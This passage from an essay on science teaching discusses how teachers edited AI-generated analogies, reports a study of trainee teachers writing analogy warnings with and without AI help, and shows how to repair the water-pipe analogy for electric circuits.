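Some of the cuts were to save time, but at least one removed a possible source of confusion. The biology teacher kept an analogy comparing transport proteins to a conveyor belt, but dropped one comparing proteins that speed up reactions to a high-speed elevator. Elevators also transport things, so pupils might have mixed up the two functions, a problem that someone checking the elevator analogy by itself could easily have missed.

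Both teachers preferred analogies that cover only one feature of a concept, unlike the watermelon analogy for fission. The biology teacher said that an analogy for thyroid hormones could explain just negative feedback (a rise in the hormones reduces their own production), and pupils could memorize the rest. An analogy that makes fewer comparisons has fewer that can be wrong, and pupils can more easily see what it is meant to explain.

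A teacher's analogy can still mislead. The biology teacher compared negative feedback to adjusting the temperature with an air conditioner's remote control. That puts a person in charge of a process that regulates itself, as the conductor analogy does. The air conditioner's thermostat would have been better.

The teachers' edits mostly made the analogies more familiar or lifelike. GPT-4o had compared antibodies to security guards who detect and eliminate intruders. The biology teacher changed "eliminate" to "capture", which is closer to what real guards do, but added that the guards hand intruders to the police or reform them with a stern lecture. Reforming an intruder has no obvious counterpart in what antibodies do to germs. The physics teacher edited an analogy for finding the speed at one moment by dividing time into tiny intervals, replacing jigsaw pieces with screen pixels. Pupils know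 screens better, but both comparisons suggest that there is a smallest piece, whereas the time intervals in this method can always be made shorter.

The physics teacher did not change an analogy that compares average velocity to a video and instantaneous velocity to a snapshot. This analogy is also flawed, because a sharp photograph shows where a car is but not how fast it is moving. Yet it seems to have been one of the most helpful. The teacher reported that the class with analogies scored nearly 20% higher on a ten-question homework assignment, and attributed the gap to the other class confusing average with instantaneous velocity on the two hardest questions. If that explanation is right, a flawed analogy taught pupils the distinction they needed, as supporters of imperfect analogies would predict.

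The evidence for this benefit is weak, though. Only one class had the analogies, the teachers knew which one, and the results come from the teachers' reports. The biology teacher noticed better summaries of what proteins do, but no clear difference on a simpler topic. The comparison class received no AI analogies, so the study can't show that edited analogies work better than unedited ones. No one asked the pupils whether they thought a photograph shows speed.

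Pupils who have a teacher may not hear about an analogy's limits either. The physics teacher accepted most of a six-step procedure for teaching with analogies, but disagreed with pointing out the differences when introducing a concept.

AI might help teachers do this more often. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Preservice Science Teachers’ Analogical Reasoning* (Zorlu, 2026) compared the work of 133 trainee science teachers at a Turkish university, who each designed an analogy over four weeks to teach astronomy to middle school pupils. All had taken the same ten-week astronomy course, and none had designed an analogy before.

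| Designs that included | With AI (62 trainees) | Without AI (71 trainees) |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of the analogy's limits | 72.6% | 21.1% |
| A warning about possible mismatches | 64.5% | 33.8% |

One of the AI-aided designs compared stars to fires. A small candle can burn longer than a large wood fire, just as small stars outlive large ones. A specific warning below the analogy limits it to mass, energy and lifespan. The warning also correctly explains that stars don't get their fuel from outside or burn it like a fire, because their energy comes from nuclear fusion in their cores.

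The AI may not account for all of these differences. Zorlu did not assign the trainees at random, and the two groups chose different topics. The AI group had instructions to verify everything the AI produced. Zorlu and another lecturer also reviewed that group's analogies for scientific accuracy and pointed out problems, whereas their feedback to the other group covered only the choice of topic and the general similarity. People who have to look for errors in a draft are likely to write more warnings, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

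Zorlu also recorded whether a design contained a warning, but not whether the warning was correct or covered the most misleading point. One trainee working without AI compared the planets to students sitting at increasing distances from a heater in a cold library. A pupil could infer that planets always get colder with distance from the Sun, but Venus is hotter than Mercury. A statement that planets aren't students would count as a warning but wouldn't correct that belief. The study shows that teachers can produce more warnings with AI, but it didn't test whether those warnings work, because no pupils used the designs.

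### Repairing the water analogy

The comparison between circuits and plumbing shows what a repair involves. Suppose a pupil asks a model how a circuit works and gets this answer:

> Electricity in a wire is like water in a pipe. The battery is the pump, voltage is the water pressure and current is the flow. A resistor is a narrow section that slows the water down. A thicker wire carries more current, just as a wider pipe carries more water.

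Most of this is useful, but it invites two false inferences. A pupil may think that a resistor slows the current only while the current is inside it, as Amy did. A pupil may also use what they know about pipes to work out how much more current a thicker wire carries. A repaired version that follows Glynn's steps could read:

> A battery drives current around a circuit as a pump drives water around a closed loop of pipe. Voltage corresponds to the pressure difference the pump creates, and current to the amount of water passing any point each second. A resistor is like a narrow section of pipe, which reduces the flow around the whole loop. Wires differ from pipes in two ways. Cutting a wire stops the current, whereas water spills from a cut pipe. Doubling a wire's diameter also increases the current fourfold at the same voltage, while doubling a pipe's diameter can increase the flow sixteenfold,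 so calculations based on pipes give the wrong numbers for wires.

A model would probably include the warning about cut pipes, but beginners need the one about width more. The new sentence about resistors corrects a common mistake about water rather than giving a warning, so that pupils start with the right picture of the familiar part of the analogy.

The repaired answer is nearly three times as long as the original, which is a drawback if readers check short answers more carefully. But the model could often shorten it by using the analogy for only one feature, as the Chinese teachers recommended. A pupil who just wants to know the difference between voltage and current doesn't need the comparison with the width of pipes, or the warning about it.
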